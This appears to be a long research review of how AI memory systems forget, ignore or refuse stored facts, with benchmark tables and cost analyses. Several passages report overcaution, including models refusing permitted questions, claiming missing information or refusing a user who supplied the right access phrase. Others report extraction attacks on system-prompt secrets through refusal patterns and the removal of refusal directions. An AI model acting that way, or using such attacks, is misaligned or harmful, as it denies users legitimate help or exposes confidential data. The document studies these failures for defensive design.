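Most of the systems cannot remove anything when a user asks in conversation. Plain retrieval saves the request as another message and keeps the original. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. LightMem can merge and update entries, but only in a separate process that doesn't run during the conversation. A-MEM can't delete notes, but it can rewrite an old note when a related one arrives, which may be why it did better than the other three.

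A memory system that can delete notes does not always do so when asked. Mem0 compares each new message with similar stored facts and uses a language model to decide whether to add, update or delete. It rarely deleted facts when asked. LangMem was the only system that often succeeded in removing notes during the conversation, but Xie and colleagues had to turn on this function, which is off by default.

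Duplicate copies are another cause. A memory may store the same fact in an original message, an extracted statement and a summary. Users in BEMULA mentioned a target fact 2.5 times on average before asking the system to forget it. LangMem can delete only notes that its search has just retrieved, so it misses any copy the search doesn't find. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem's forgetting score dropped from 66.7 percent in the shortest conversations to 21.9 percent in the longest. Requests to forget a whole category or period of time were the hardest, since the entries they cover may have few words in common.

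Some systems instead removed or withheld too much. LangMem with GPT-5.6-Luna deleted facts that nobody had mentioned in a request, including a user's street address. Its preservation score was only 20.0 percent, but over-deletion may not be the only cause. Even in the control dialogues, this version of LangMem could answer only half of the questions about the target facts, so it had probably failed to store many of the other facts as well.

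A model that has the full conversation in its prompt can't delete anything, so it can only follow or ignore a request to forget. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed these requests too broadly. It got 81 preservation questions wrong, and in 66 of these cases it replied that it didn't have the information, although nobody had asked it to forget that fact. Its forgetting score of 53.6 percent, the highest in the study, is therefore less meaningful, because some of its correct refusals may have come from the same general reluctance to answer.

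Goel and colleagues' deletion test gives some idea of how much a proper deletion function helps. In their setup, the surrounding software recognises a request to delete and passes it to the memory before the model replies. MilaMem, which uses a language model to find the matching entries, carried out 47 of 100 requests. Letta, whose built-in agent can edit part of its memory, carried out 19. Mem0 and HippoRAG 2 carried out none, but the researchers connected Mem0 without its function for deleting individual records, and HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only when given its exact text.

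The same test includes 164 questions about facts that depend on something the user has corrected, and no system answered more than six correctly. Replacing an old value looked nearly solved in BEMULA, which tests directly for the new value, so storing a correction is evidently much easier than revising everything that follows from it.

Both studies test requests in ordinary language. Many products also let users open a list of memories and delete entries by hand, and neither study shows that this fails. Manual deletion would help with duplicates only if the list shows every copy. Even MilaMem only hides deleted entries from searches and keeps their text in a log of everything the system has received.

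### Messages that reveal a secret without stating it

Removing every copy of a statement may still leave enough evidence to infer it. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 456 invented secrets in 15 conversations averaging 2,893 messages. Every secret has a disclosure (the messages that state it) and a trail of evidence (ordinary messages that together imply it). In one kind of trail, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and records of a dinner name the owner's spouse.

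The researchers marked every smallest combination of messages that is enough to reveal a secret. Call the disclosure $D$ and the collection of these combinations $\mathcal{S}$. Deleting a set of messages $X$ removes the secret only if

$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}.$$

The deletion has to include the whole disclosure and at least one message from every revealing combination. A typical secret has eight evidence messages that form about 16 combinations. These combinations overlap, so deleting three well-chosen messages besides the disclosure is usually enough, and five are always enough.

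Zhang and colleagues measure what remains in two ways. Native recovery is the share of secrets a model can identify when it searches the memory normally. Residual recovery is the share it can identify when the researchers give it all the surviving evidence. The model chooses among four options and may decline to answer. It never identified a secret without the relevant messages, so lucky guesses don't affect the results.

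Deleting only the disclosure made the memory look much safer than it was. In a simple store that retrieves individual messages, native recovery fell from 91–95 percent to 57–60 percent, depending on the model. But residual recovery stayed between 85 and 99 percent across all five memory designs in the study.

The researchers then let a language model choose ten more messages to delete from the 20 that the memory's own search ranked highest for the request. Ten deletions would always be enough if the model chose the right ones. Residual recovery nevertheless remained between 39 and 76 percent. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the simple store, native recovery was down to 10.3 percent and residual recovery was 44.3 percent. So for about three quarters of the secrets that the model could still work out from the evidence, the ordinary search no longer revealed the problem:

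$$\frac{44.3 - 10.3}{44.3} \approx 0.77.$$

Much of the difficulty is finding the evidence. In further trials on 144 secrets, searching more widely while deleting the same number of messages helped more than deleting all 20 original candidates. A search finds messages that resemble the request, but a dinner record may share no words with it. In the simple store, 67 to 73 percent of the secrets that depend on such chains survived the cleanup. At most 18 percent survived when the secret was a total of several amounts and losing any one of them broke the calculation.

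Residual recovery describes a demanding case, because an ordinary questioner wouldn't already have the evidence collected. The researchers also designed every secret to leave many traces, and many real secrets may leave fewer. But the test is easier on the systems than real use would be in one respect, because deleting a message also deletes every summary or note derived from it. A real memory often doesn't track these links, so it would leave additional copies behind.

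Whether such a secret should count as forgotten depends, as with an instruction to ignore, on whether the request covers only the statement or also the conclusion. Xie and colleagues' requests about unstated conclusions cover the conclusion, and a system can pass their test either by deleting the facts behind it or by keeping them and declining to draw it. Most people who ask an assistant to forget a diagnosis probably mean the diagnosis itself, however the assistant might learn it.

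### What a rule prevents and what it cannot foresee

A rule that filters text before it is stored avoids several of these problems. Text that never enters the memory doesn't have to be deleted later, and it leaves no copies in summaries or logs if the filter comes before all of them. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, MilaMem's filter kept out 84 percent of the prohibited facts, while its deletion function carried out 47 percent of later requests. These figures can't be compared precisely, because the filter had to judge single sentences and the deletion function had to find facts in long conversations. But that difference is also part of the filter's advantage, since it only has to judge a new entry and doesn't have to find everything the memory has built from it.

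The filter's mistakes are harder to reverse than those of a system that stores too much, which can delete or withhold the excess later. If the filter drops a permitted fact, nobody may notice until a question goes unanswered. The right balance between missed facts and leaks depends on the use, but a clinic would probably want staff to see what the filter rejects for the first few weeks.

Whoever sets a rule also has to name in advance what the user will want kept out. Of the 135 requests in BEMULA, 26 are about a whole category, and this is the only one of the six types that resembles a rule someone could easily have set beforehand. The others mostly depend on later events, such as when the user moves on from a bad month, changes a preference or regrets mentioning something. Xie and colleagues chose this mix, so it doesn't show how often real users make each kind of request.

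A rule would also do little to protect a secret that other messages imply. If a filter had blocked every message that states one of the secrets in Zhang and colleagues' study, the memory would hold the same content as it does after someone deletes the disclosure and everything derived from it. In that condition, 85 to 99 percent of the secrets were still recoverable. To do better, the filter would have to recognise a contract or a dinner record as sensitive before the messages that make it sensitive had arrived. A broader rule, such as one against storing anything about a particular person, could prevent such recovery, but it would also exclude much harmless and useful information.

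A forget request can also contain a rule for the future, and a system has to work out whether it does. A user who asks an assistant to forget an old address presumably still wants it to learn the new one. A user in BEMULA who says "Don't store any of my financial information" seems to want the assistant not to store new financial facts either. But the benchmark tests relearning after every request except replacements, and it rewards the system for storing a new fact of the same kind. A system that kept following this user's request would therefore lose points. This can't explain the low scores, because the systems did best on relearning, but a future version should mark which requests also apply to new information.

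The clinic needs both methods. Before it processes the first transcript, it can set a rule against storing names and diagnoses, but it will still need a reliable way to delete a patient's data if the patient withdraws consent. The system should record which transcript each note came from, so that deleting the transcript also deletes everything the system wrote from it.

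## Refusing to answer about a stored fact

Sometimes an agent should store a fact but refuse to discuss it. The clinic might want a nurse to answer every question about doses, even when a transcript contains an answer. Refusing is a different skill from ignoring, and some models that are very poor at ignoring facts, such as Gemma3-12B, are quite good at refusing to discuss them.

The table shows each system's refusal scores on the fact benchmark of Bennett and colleagues next to its selectivity, in percent. The number of wrong refusals is calculated from precision $P$ and recall $R$. For every 100 questions a model should refuse, it also refuses $100 \times R\,(1/P - 1)$ that it should answer.

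| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong refusals per 100 forbidden questions | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, all documents in the prompt | 60.2 | 22.3 | 32.5 | 15 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, all documents in the prompt | 93.0 | 62.8 | 74.9 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Gemma3-12B, all documents in the prompt | 73.8 | 86.4 | 79.6 | 31 | 1.2 |
| Llama3-8B with retrieval | 64.8 | 36.3 | 46.5 | 20 | 29.0 |
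| Llama3-8B with HippoRAG | 68.2 | 36.8 | 47.8 | 17 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-14B with retrieval | 73.9 | 45.1 | 56.0 | 16 | 19.0 |
| Gemma3-12B with retrieval | 64.2 | 84.2 | 72.9 | 47 | 22.6 |
| Llama3-8B, all notes in the prompt | 90.7 | 71.3 | 79.8 | 7 | 84.7 |
| Llama3-8B, notes fetched by retrieval | 90.9 | 77.8 | 83.8 | 8 | 85.1 |
| Fine-tuned, all documents in the prompt | 92.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 7 | 51.5 |
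| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 65.6 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 39 | 61.8 |
| MemoryLLM | 100.0 | below 1 | below 1 | 0 | 19.2 |
| GNM | 88.7 | 98.1 | 93.2 | 12 | 77.4 |

MemoryLLM's results show why a test needs both precision and recall. Its precision was perfect, but it had refused only a handful of times, and its precision fell to 25 percent in a later test. A model that replied "Sorry" to everything would have a recall of 100 percent but would wrongly refuse many questions.

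GNM has the highest F1, but it wrongly refuses more questions than the fine-tuned in-context model. For every 100 forbidden questions, GNM failed to refuse 2 and wrongly refused about 12 others, while the in-context model failed to refuse 13 and wrongly refused 7 others. GNM is preferable if a missed refusal would expose something private, but the in-context model might be better for an agent that mainly has to be useful.

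The fine-tuned retrieval model did much worse, mostly because it wrongly refused questions. Retrieval also lowered precision for the untrained Qwen and Gemma. Perhaps a question about Kenya retrieves the document about Angola, which contains an instruction to refuse, and the model applies that instruction to Kenya as well. The written notes avoid this because they name the exact subjects to refuse. They also raised Llama3-8B's recall from 22.3 to 71.3 percent, so the model can refuse fairly well when it doesn't have to work out which facts a category covers.

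Llama's low score with full documents depends partly on the prompt. The wording with the highest recall, 69.8 percent, had a precision of only 41.5 percent, so the model wrongly refused almost one permitted question for every forbidden question in the test. That wording made the model refuse more often without making it much better at distinguishing forbidden questions from permitted ones.

### Why refusing seems to be easier

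The likely reason is that a refusal has one fixed output. Once a model recognises a forbidden subject, it only has to write "Sorry", which the instruction supplies. The sentence about Angola helps the model refuse by making the subject easy to recognise. When the model should ignore that sentence, it has to recover "Africa" while "Antarctica" is in its prompt, which makes the task harder.

This is an inference, but Qwen's results fit it. With retrieval, which sometimes fails to fetch a document, Qwen's refusal recall fell by about 18 points and its selectivity rose by 16. Llama's results fit it less well, because retrieval improved both measures.

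Instructions that combine learning one category with refusing another and ignoring the rest provide better evidence. Given the same document and instruction, the fine-tuned in-context model refused most of what it should have refused but ignored almost nothing, with a refusal F1 of 83.1 and a selectivity of only 4.0 percent. GNM's refusal F1 was slightly lower, at 82.1. Its recall dropped to 75.2 percent, with a precision of 90.4 percent, while the in-context model had a recall of 84.3 percent and a precision of 82 percent. The fine-tuned retrieval model had a refusal F1 of 78.9, and untrained Llama3-8B had 31.7.

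Bennett and colleagues also test the two skills differently. They judge a refusal by what the model writes, but they seem to judge ignoring by whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. A model that writes "Sorry" when asked about Angola may still give "Antarctica" a higher probability than "Africa". To test the explanation directly, researchers could ask a model to reply "unknown" to questions about facts it should ignore. If it did this as reliably as it refuses, the hard part would be recovering the original answer, not choosing which facts to exclude.

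### Training a model to reply that it forgot

An earlier study trained models to refuse facts that they had learned in pretraining. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, put a word such as "Paris" between two special markers at the start of the prompt. Asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should then reply "forgot". If the marked word is "Japan", it should answer "Paris" as usual. With $u$ for the marked word, $q$ for the question and $r$ for the normal answer, the training loss is

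$$L = -\sum_{\text{answer is } u} \log p(\text{"forgot"} \mid u, q) \;-\; \sum_{\text{answer is not } u} \log p(r \mid u, q).$$

The researchers trained the model on questions about authors, then tested it on other questions about authors and on general world facts. The forget score is the percentage of questions about the marked word that the model answers with "forgot", and the retain score is the percentage of other questions that it answers correctly.

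| Model | Authors: forget | Authors: retain | World facts: forget | World facts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, five examples in the prompt, untrained | 90.0 | 25.0 | 95.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained | 85.0 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 42.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained | 100.0 | 80.0 | 89.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 90.0 | 75.0 | 46.2 | 74.4 |

Without training, Llama 2 replied "forgot" far too often. Training mostly fixed this on questions about authors, though those scores are all multiples of five, so each probably rests on about 20 questions. The trained Llama models' retain scores on world facts were low, but much of the loss may come from questions they couldn't answer anyway rather than from refusing too much. A comparison method that never produced "forgot" scored only 43.6 percent on world facts with the 7B model.

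Takashiro and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the internal vectors of earlier layers. This shows which word each layer would produce if the network stopped there. "Paris" appeared in the middle layers, and "forgot" only in the last one. They concluded that the models "pretend to forget", meaning that they form the answer internally and replace it at the end.

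That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment's design made it likely from the start. The marked word is the answer, so a model can hardly tell whether the Eiffel Tower question concerns Paris without first working out that the answer is Paris. An instruction that named the Eiffel Tower instead wouldn't require this. Also, "Paris" appeared while the model was processing an earlier token than the one at which it chose "forgot". And the logit lens only reads the vectors, so it can't show that the last layer replaced one answer with the other.

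### Later tests of what remains behind a refusal

Later studies give stronger evidence that a model can refuse a question and still store the answer. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested five models that refused at least 98.6 percent of the test questions. Disabling the internal direction that produces refusals cut the refusal rate to at most 3.1 percent. The defence had mostly damaged the models' ability to produce the answers, rather than recognise them. They wrote correct answers less often than models without the defence, but when they ranked four candidates, they put the right one first 94 to 99 percent of the time.

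Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. They asked it 120 questions about invented people whose profiles it had learned. The model refused every time when they prompted it to reply "I don't know", and 92.5 percent of the time when they added a refusal vector to its last layer. When it had to choose one of four options, it still picked the right one 43.3 percent of the time with the prompt and 45.8 percent with the vector, compared with 64.2 percent with neither and 25 percent by chance.

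Neither intervention changed the weights, so the model kept everything it had learned, yet the multiple-choice test recovered only part of it. A poor score on such a test therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is gone. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to refuse while making the words of the answer less probable. That model picked the right option 27.7 percent of the time, averaged over different option orders, which is close to chance. Training can therefore weaken the answer as well as teach the model to refuse.

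There is also a mathematical reason why a network's output can hide what its internal vectors contain. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, consider the final vector $h$, from which the network computes a score for every possible next word as $Wh + b$. Suppose moving $h$ in some direction $v$ adds the same amount to every score:

$$W(h + cv) + b = Wh + b + c\lambda\mathbf{1}.$$

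Here $c$ is the size of the move, $\lambda$ is a constant and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the position along $v$ can carry information without changing the output. This shows that hiding is possible, but not that models do it, so the researchers trained small decoders on the internal vectors of models that had supposedly forgotten certain facts. One model gave 2004 as the year of a stag party, while a decoder on an earlier layer produced the correct year, 2005. These models had learned to suppress answers rather than to refuse, so the result is only indirect evidence about refusals.

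Nobody has run these tests on GNM's refusals. A simple test would ask GNM a forbidden question about Angola and allow only Africa, Antarctica, Asia or Europe as answers, not "Sorry". GNM could choose "Africa" from its original knowledge, so only a preference for "Antarctica" would show that it had kept the document's claim.

### What a refusal gives away

Even if nobody can extract the answer, a refusal can reveal that the agent holds something. How much it reveals depends on how often the agent refuses when it holds nothing:

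$$\frac{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{refusal})}{P(\text{no fact} \mid \text{refusal})} = \frac{P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{fact})}{P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{no fact})} \times \frac{P(\text{fact})}{P(\text{no fact})}.$$

Suppose the clinic's agent refuses 98 percent of questions about patients with a sensitive diagnosis on file and 5 percent of the same questions about other patients. Someone who thought a neighbour had a 10 percent chance of having such a diagnosis should raise that to about 69 percent after one refusal. Better precision makes refusals more revealing, because if the agent refused only when a sensitive diagnosis was on file, any refusal would confirm the diagnosis.

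*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) found a practical version of this leak. Models were asked to repeat a list of three-character strings, one of which was part of a secret password. Some repeated every string except that one and explained that it overlapped with confidential information. DeepSeek's model gave no explanation but still refused only when the list contained the fragment. There are about 238,000 strings of three letters or digits, so an attacker could test them all with roughly 9,000 such lists and then assemble the password.

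Longer replies can reveal a secret without stating it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. The word itself never appeared, but a second model could often identify which of two stories went with the word, with up to 79 percent accuracy. When told to avoid anything associated with the word, most models overcompensated. One that had to hide "patience" wrote about a man hurling a plate and speeding down a highway. The second model then usually picked the wrong story, so reversing its choice usually gave the right one.

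This trace is limited. With the stronger instruction, a guesser named the exact word in only 2 of 210 trials, down from 45, and short jokes leaked nothing. A bare "Sorry" also gives no hint of the content. But an agent that avoids mentioning a diagnosis throughout a long letter may still hint at it to a careful reader.

### Refusals that cover too much

Refusals can also spread to permitted questions on related subjects. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to reply "No idea" about certain topics, then asked it 400 permitted questions about related topics, each in ten wordings. The model refused or broke down in 4.2 percent of its replies. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for questions about space missions to 9.0 percent for those related to the Cod Wars, a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland. The model refused almost 12 percent of the questions in at least one wording,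 so a user who gets a refusal may get an answer by rephrasing the question.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the method refused only 1.2 percent of the questions it should still have answered. When they left out the training on permitted questions, the model refused all of them. Examples of what a model should still answer are evidently as important as examples of what it should refuse.

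A model may also misjudge who is allowed to know. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o was told to reveal the subject of a symposium only to someone with the right access phrase. A user supplied the phrase, but GPT-4o still refused.

A related problem is that a model may fail to use the fact when users supply it themselves. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, removed facts from Gemma-2B-IT with six methods and then put the same facts in the prompt. Performance on questions about those facts fell by 15.5 to 100 percent, depending on the method. These methods suppress knowledge rather than teach a particular refusal, but an instruction to refuse also raises the question of whether the model should use a fact the user supplies. If a patient writes down her own dose and asks what time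 to take it, the clinic probably wants the agent to use what she wrote, and the instruction should include that exception.

### Choosing between refusing, ignoring and never storing

Ignoring a stored fact is better than refusing to answer when the model can give an acceptable answer without it. A user who wants an assistant to forget her taste in coffee still expects a recommendation at a café rather than a refusal. Similarly, when the clinic's current protocols cover the same drug as the old ones, the agent can ignore the old dose and give the new one.

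If the protocols don't mention the drug, ignoring is riskier because the agent would fall back on what it learned in training, which could be wrong for this patient. It should refuse and send the patient to a nurse. Refusing reveals little, since everyone knows the clinic prescribes drugs.

Information that would do harm if extracted should never reach the memory, and an instruction in the prompt is a weak way to keep it out. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested agents that fetch business records containing protected fields. The contents of these fields reached the model in all 105 cases when only the prompt stated the rules for them, but never when software enforced the rules on each request. The software protected only the fields specified to it, though, and sensitive values elsewhere in the records reached the model in all seven cases that tested this.

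An agent that hasn't stored a diagnosis can still guess at one. The clinic can prevent this by also having the agent decline every question about any patient's diagnosis, whether or not the patient has one. The agent doesn't need a list of names to follow this rule, and its refusals reveal nothing about a particular patient. The drawback is that patients will have to ask a member of staff about their own diagnosis.

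## Whether selectivity must cost accuracy

A memory that stores and uses everything it reads would score about 100 on accuracy and 0 on selectivity. One that stores nothing would score about 0 on accuracy and, if the model knew every original answer, 100 on selectivity. Neither needs the instruction. A system could also store each fact at random with probability $p$, for an accuracy of $100p$ and a selectivity of $100(1-p)$. These add up to 100, so each point gained in selectivity lowers accuracy by one point.

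Systems not trained on instructions are close to this line in Bennett and colleagues' fact test, unless they write notes. For eight such systems that don't write notes, accuracy and selectivity add up to between 98.4 and 104.0, so the differences between these systems don't show that following instructions lowers accuracy.

### Which systems beat which

Let $A$ be a system's accuracy and $S$ its selectivity. System 1 dominates system 2 if

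$$A_1 \ge A_2 \quad \text{and} \quad S_1 \ge S_2,$$

with at least one of the two strictly greater. The frontier is the set of systems that no other system dominates. Along it, no available system improves one measure without worsening the other.

| System | Accuracy | Selectivity | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, all documents in the prompt | 98.5 | 1.2 | yes |
| Qwen3-14B, all documents in the prompt | 97.4 | 2.7 | yes |
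| GNM | 95.8 | 77.4 | yes |
| Llama3-8B, all notes in the prompt | 70.0 | 84.7 | yes |
| Llama3-8B, notes fetched by retrieval | 61.4 | 85.1 | yes |
| MemoryLLM | 81.8 | 19.2 | no |
| Fine-tuned, all documents in the prompt | 79.1 | 51.5 | no |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 74.5 | 61.8 | no |

GNM dominates the last three systems and the five untrained ones that the table omits. Gemma and Qwen are on the frontier only because they use nearly everything they read. Sending two fifths of the documents to GNM and the rest to Gemma would match Qwen's accuracy with a selectivity of about 32. Retrieving the notes lowers accuracy by 8.6 points and raises selectivity by only 0.4 points, which is rarely worthwhile. The practical choice is therefore between GNM and the system that keeps all its notes in the prompt.

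*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) applies the same definition of a frontier to accuracy and efficiency, and proves that any finite set of models has one. A frontier among the tested systems therefore doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, and a new system could still beat every system on it.

### Better training can improve both

GNM is 16.7 points more accurate than the fine-tuned in-context model and 25.9 points more selective. It also improves on MemoryLLM, its starting point, by 14.0 points in accuracy and 58.2 in selectivity. The two share a memory design, so this gain comes from training. When one instruction combines learning and refusing, GNM is as accurate as the in-context model and much more selective.

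The six training runs on preferences show no sign of a trade-off either. GNM's most accurate run, at 95.4 percent, also had the lowest Leak of any GNM run, at 3.7 percent. The in-context model's most accurate run had a lower Leak than that model's average. Six runs are too few to establish a pattern, but if selectivity always reduced accuracy, the more accurate runs should have had higher Leak.

Minder and colleagues provide a more striking example, because a model that gets 95 percent of their pairs right must follow the passage at least 95 percent of the time when told to use it and ignore it at least 95 percent of the time when told to ignore it. No system in the table does both. Their task is much easier, but it shows that a model can be good at both using text and ignoring it.

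### Why doubtful cases still force a choice

The best argument that selectivity has a cost concerns facts that an instruction may or may not cover. Suppose a system estimates the probability $\pi$ that the instruction tells it to learn a fact, and stores the fact if $\pi$ is at least some threshold $t$. If it always uses what it stores and otherwise gives the original answer, then

$$A(t) = P(\pi \ge t \mid \text{fact to learn}), \qquad S(t) = P(\pi < t \mid \text{fact to ignore}).$$

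Raising the threshold $t$ can never increase accuracy or reduce selectivity. If the system rates some facts it should ignore as more relevant than some facts it should learn, no threshold sorts every fact correctly. Better training can separate the two groups further, and the trade-off disappears if the separation is perfect.

Some sentences in real documents, like the one about the penicillin rash, will probably still fit two categories, and a better model can't settle which one applies if the instruction leaves it open. As a system improves, it can become more selective without becoming less accurate, but when it is unsure about a fact, it must risk either wrongly keeping it or wrongly leaving it out.

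### How much worse a leak has to be

The choice between GNM and the notes depends on how harmful the two mistakes are. Take equal numbers of questions about facts to learn and facts to ignore. For every 100 of each, the notes system misses 30.0 facts and wrongly uses 15.3, while GNM misses 4.2 and wrongly uses 22.6. Let a missed fact cost 1 and a leak cost $r$. The notes are preferable if

$$30.0 + 15.3r < 4.2 + 22.6r, \quad \text{so} \quad r > \frac{25.8}{7.3} \approx 3.5.$$

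GNM is the better choice if a leak is less than about 3.5 times as harmful as a missed fact. The clinic might well consider an outdated dose more than 3.5 times as harmful as a question the agent fails to answer from the transcripts. For an assistant that recommends coffee, the two mistakes are probably about equally bad.

This calculation counts every failure of selectivity as a leak, although some are only gaps in the model's knowledge. If the gaps are equally large in both systems, they cancel out and the threshold stays at 3.5. Equal gaps are plausible because both systems use Llama-3 models with 8 billion weights, but GNM's training may have changed its model's knowledge.

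The threshold for $r$ is also sensitive to small differences in selectivity. It would rise from 3.5 to 6.0 if another training run made GNM three points more selective, and fall to 2.5 if the run made it three points less selective. Bennett and colleagues trained GNM on facts only once, so 3.5 is a rough guide.

### Many facts to ignore for each fact to learn

Real documents seldom contain equal numbers of wanted and unwanted facts. One test set in the fact benchmark has 726 documents with 3,997 facts, or about 5.5 per document. An instruction to learn one category covers one fact per document, which leaves about 4.5 to ignore. The table gives the expected number of mistakes over ten such documents if someone asks about every fact once.

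| System | Missed, out of 10 facts to learn | Wrongly used, out of 45 facts to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| Llama3-8B, all notes in the prompt | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Fine-tuned, all documents in the prompt | 2.1 | 21.8 |

GNM's selectivity of 77.4 sounds fairly high, but it means that roughly one ignored fact per document still affects an answer. The notes system now makes slightly fewer mistakes in total. With $n$ questions about ignored facts for each question about a learned one, the notes are preferable if

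$$r > \frac{25.8}{7.3\,n}.$$

For $n = 4.5$, the threshold falls to about 0.8, so the notes would be the better choice even if a leak were slightly less harmful than a missed fact.

Knowledge gaps affect the count per document much more than they affect the choice between the systems. If 15 of GNM's 22.6 points were gaps, only 7.6 would be leaks, or about one for every three documents. The count also depends on what users ask. If they ask mostly about facts the agent was supposed to learn, $n$ would be lower than an estimate based on the documents. A clinic could estimate $n$ from its call records before choosing a system.

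### Design choices that shift the balance

Training can favour one kind of mistake through the weights in its loss. In the preference training, errors on preferences to learn count three times as much as errors on preferences to ignore. This is like setting $r$ to one third. For a system that knows how uncertain it is, the threshold that minimises the expected cost follows from comparing the two mistakes. Storing a fact risks a leak with an expected cost of $(1-\pi)r$, and dropping it risks a miss with an expected cost of $\pi$. The system should store the fact if

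$$\pi > \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

The model should store anything with more than a 25 percent chance of being wanted when $r = 1/3$, but only things with more than a 78 percent chance when $r = 3.5$.

The choice of training questions also favours accuracy. For each new conversation, the program samples one question about the preference to learn and one about a preference to ignore, although the average conversation has about 2.5 to ignore. Combined with the threefold weight, this makes each preference to learn count about 7.5 times as much as each one to ignore. Training on facts has no reported threefold weight but uses the same even sampling, which may be one reason GNM misses so few facts and leaks more. Bennett and colleagues don't report results with other weights, so it isn't known how much selectivity GNM would gain from a different balance, or how much accuracy it would lose.

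The prompt similarly influences a system that writes notes. Bennett and colleagues warn the model in their prompt that any permitted fact it leaves out is lost forever, which should encourage it to keep doubtful facts. They also require the checklist that brought more of the wanted facts into the notes, but they don't report how it affected unwanted facts. The checklist may have improved the model's sorting or made it keep more of everything.

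The researchers report accuracy and selectivity for five prompts they tried on the preference benchmark, using the untrained model with conversations in its prompt. One prompt had an accuracy of 69.4 and a selectivity of 62.8, and another had an accuracy of 63.9 and a selectivity of 66.7. For each of the other three, one of these two did at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. The researchers chose the more selective prompt because they considered selectivity the harder goal. These two prompts differ by two questions about preferences to learn and three about preferences to ignore, so the difference could easily be chance.

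How broadly an instruction describes a category also matters. In the preference benchmark, the description of food includes "hosted gatherings centered on food". One user says, "I host weekly Sunday dinners with extended family," which the dataset labels as a family preference. A model that follows the instruction literally would remember this statement, and the test would count its use as a leak. A narrower description would prevent this but might exclude dinner parties that count as food. Rewording an instruction is the easiest adjustment to try first because, unlike changing the loss weights, it requires no retraining.

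Filtering what an agent reads from its memory can make it much less helpful or barely affect it, depending on the subject. In Goel and colleagues' message-writing test, the filter cut the share of messages about family matters that leaked information from 58.6 to 29.9 percent, while the share that were helpful stayed at 74.7 percent. For messages about education, both shares fell by about ten percentage points. Testing a filter on its intended subject is therefore more informative than averaging results over all subjects.

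### What a single score hides

A system with GNM's scores reversed, 77.4 for accuracy and 95.8 for selectivity, would have the same harmonic mean of the two. If a leak cost ten times as much as a missed fact, GNM's mistakes would cost more than three times as much as those of the reversed system. *Tug of Watts* (2026), a study of energy use and accuracy in medical question answering, describes another way to combine two measures, which rates each system by its distance from the ideal point. On accuracy and selectivity, that distance is

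$$\sqrt{4.2^2 + 22.6^2} \approx 23.0$$

for GNM and 33.7 for the notes system. GNM wins, but only because the formula treats a missed fact and a leak as equally bad.

The proportions of permitted and prohibited facts in a test can also reverse a ranking. Goel and colleagues' test of rules about storing has eleven permitted facts for every prohibited one, so MilaMem without a filter handled 91.7 percent of all decisions correctly by storing everything. With the filter, it handled 84.5 percent correctly. Averaging the success rates for permitted and prohibited facts gives 50.0 percent without the filter and at least 84.4 percent with it. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which neither average measures. The filter blocked 81 prohibited facts and 164 permitted ones, so in these proportions it is worthwhile if storing a prohibited fact does more than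 twice as much harm as losing a permitted one.

Even a score that requires messages to be both helpful and free of leaks can rank an agent with no memory above some that have one. The agent with no memory met both requirements in 33.2 percent of cases, compared with 22.8 to 30.9 percent for the five unfiltered memory systems. MilaMem with the filter reached 46.0 percent. Goel and colleagues report their measures side by side for this reason, although readers must then decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

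Adding a measure can also change which systems are on the frontier. For preferences, GNM beats the fine-tuned in-context model on both accuracy and Leak, but the in-context model keeps its no-memory answers more often, so neither system dominates the other if that is counted as a third measure.

### Varying one system instead of comparing several

The most direct way to measure the trade-off would be to vary one setting of one system and plot both scores. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* does something close to this with a steering direction that shifts a model between the text in its prompt and its own knowledge. With the weakest evidence in the prompt, steering raised the share of answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave from its own knowledge from 33.7 to 56.8 percent. With the strongest evidence, steering raised it from 17.1 to 47.9 percent. Even with steering, the model used its own knowledge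 less often when the evidence was stronger.

This measures how readily a model shifts from one source to another, not how well it selects. If the same setting applied to every question, it would reduce the use of wanted and unwanted facts together, much like the coin toss. The plotted curves are also averages over many questions, so a smooth curve doesn't mean individual answers change smoothly.

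For learning instructions, nobody seems to have published such a curve. Researchers could retrain GNM with several ratios of the loss weights and plot accuracy against selectivity for each. With less computation, they could have the note-writing model estimate the probability that the instruction covers each fact, then vary the threshold for keeping it. If GNM's curve passed above the notes system's 70.0 and 84.7, GNM could replace the notes without losing on either measure. The same test with Qwen3-14B writing and reading the notes might instead favor the notes system. If Qwen reached the estimated accuracy of about 90 percent and matched Llama's selectivity, little of GNM's advantage would remain.
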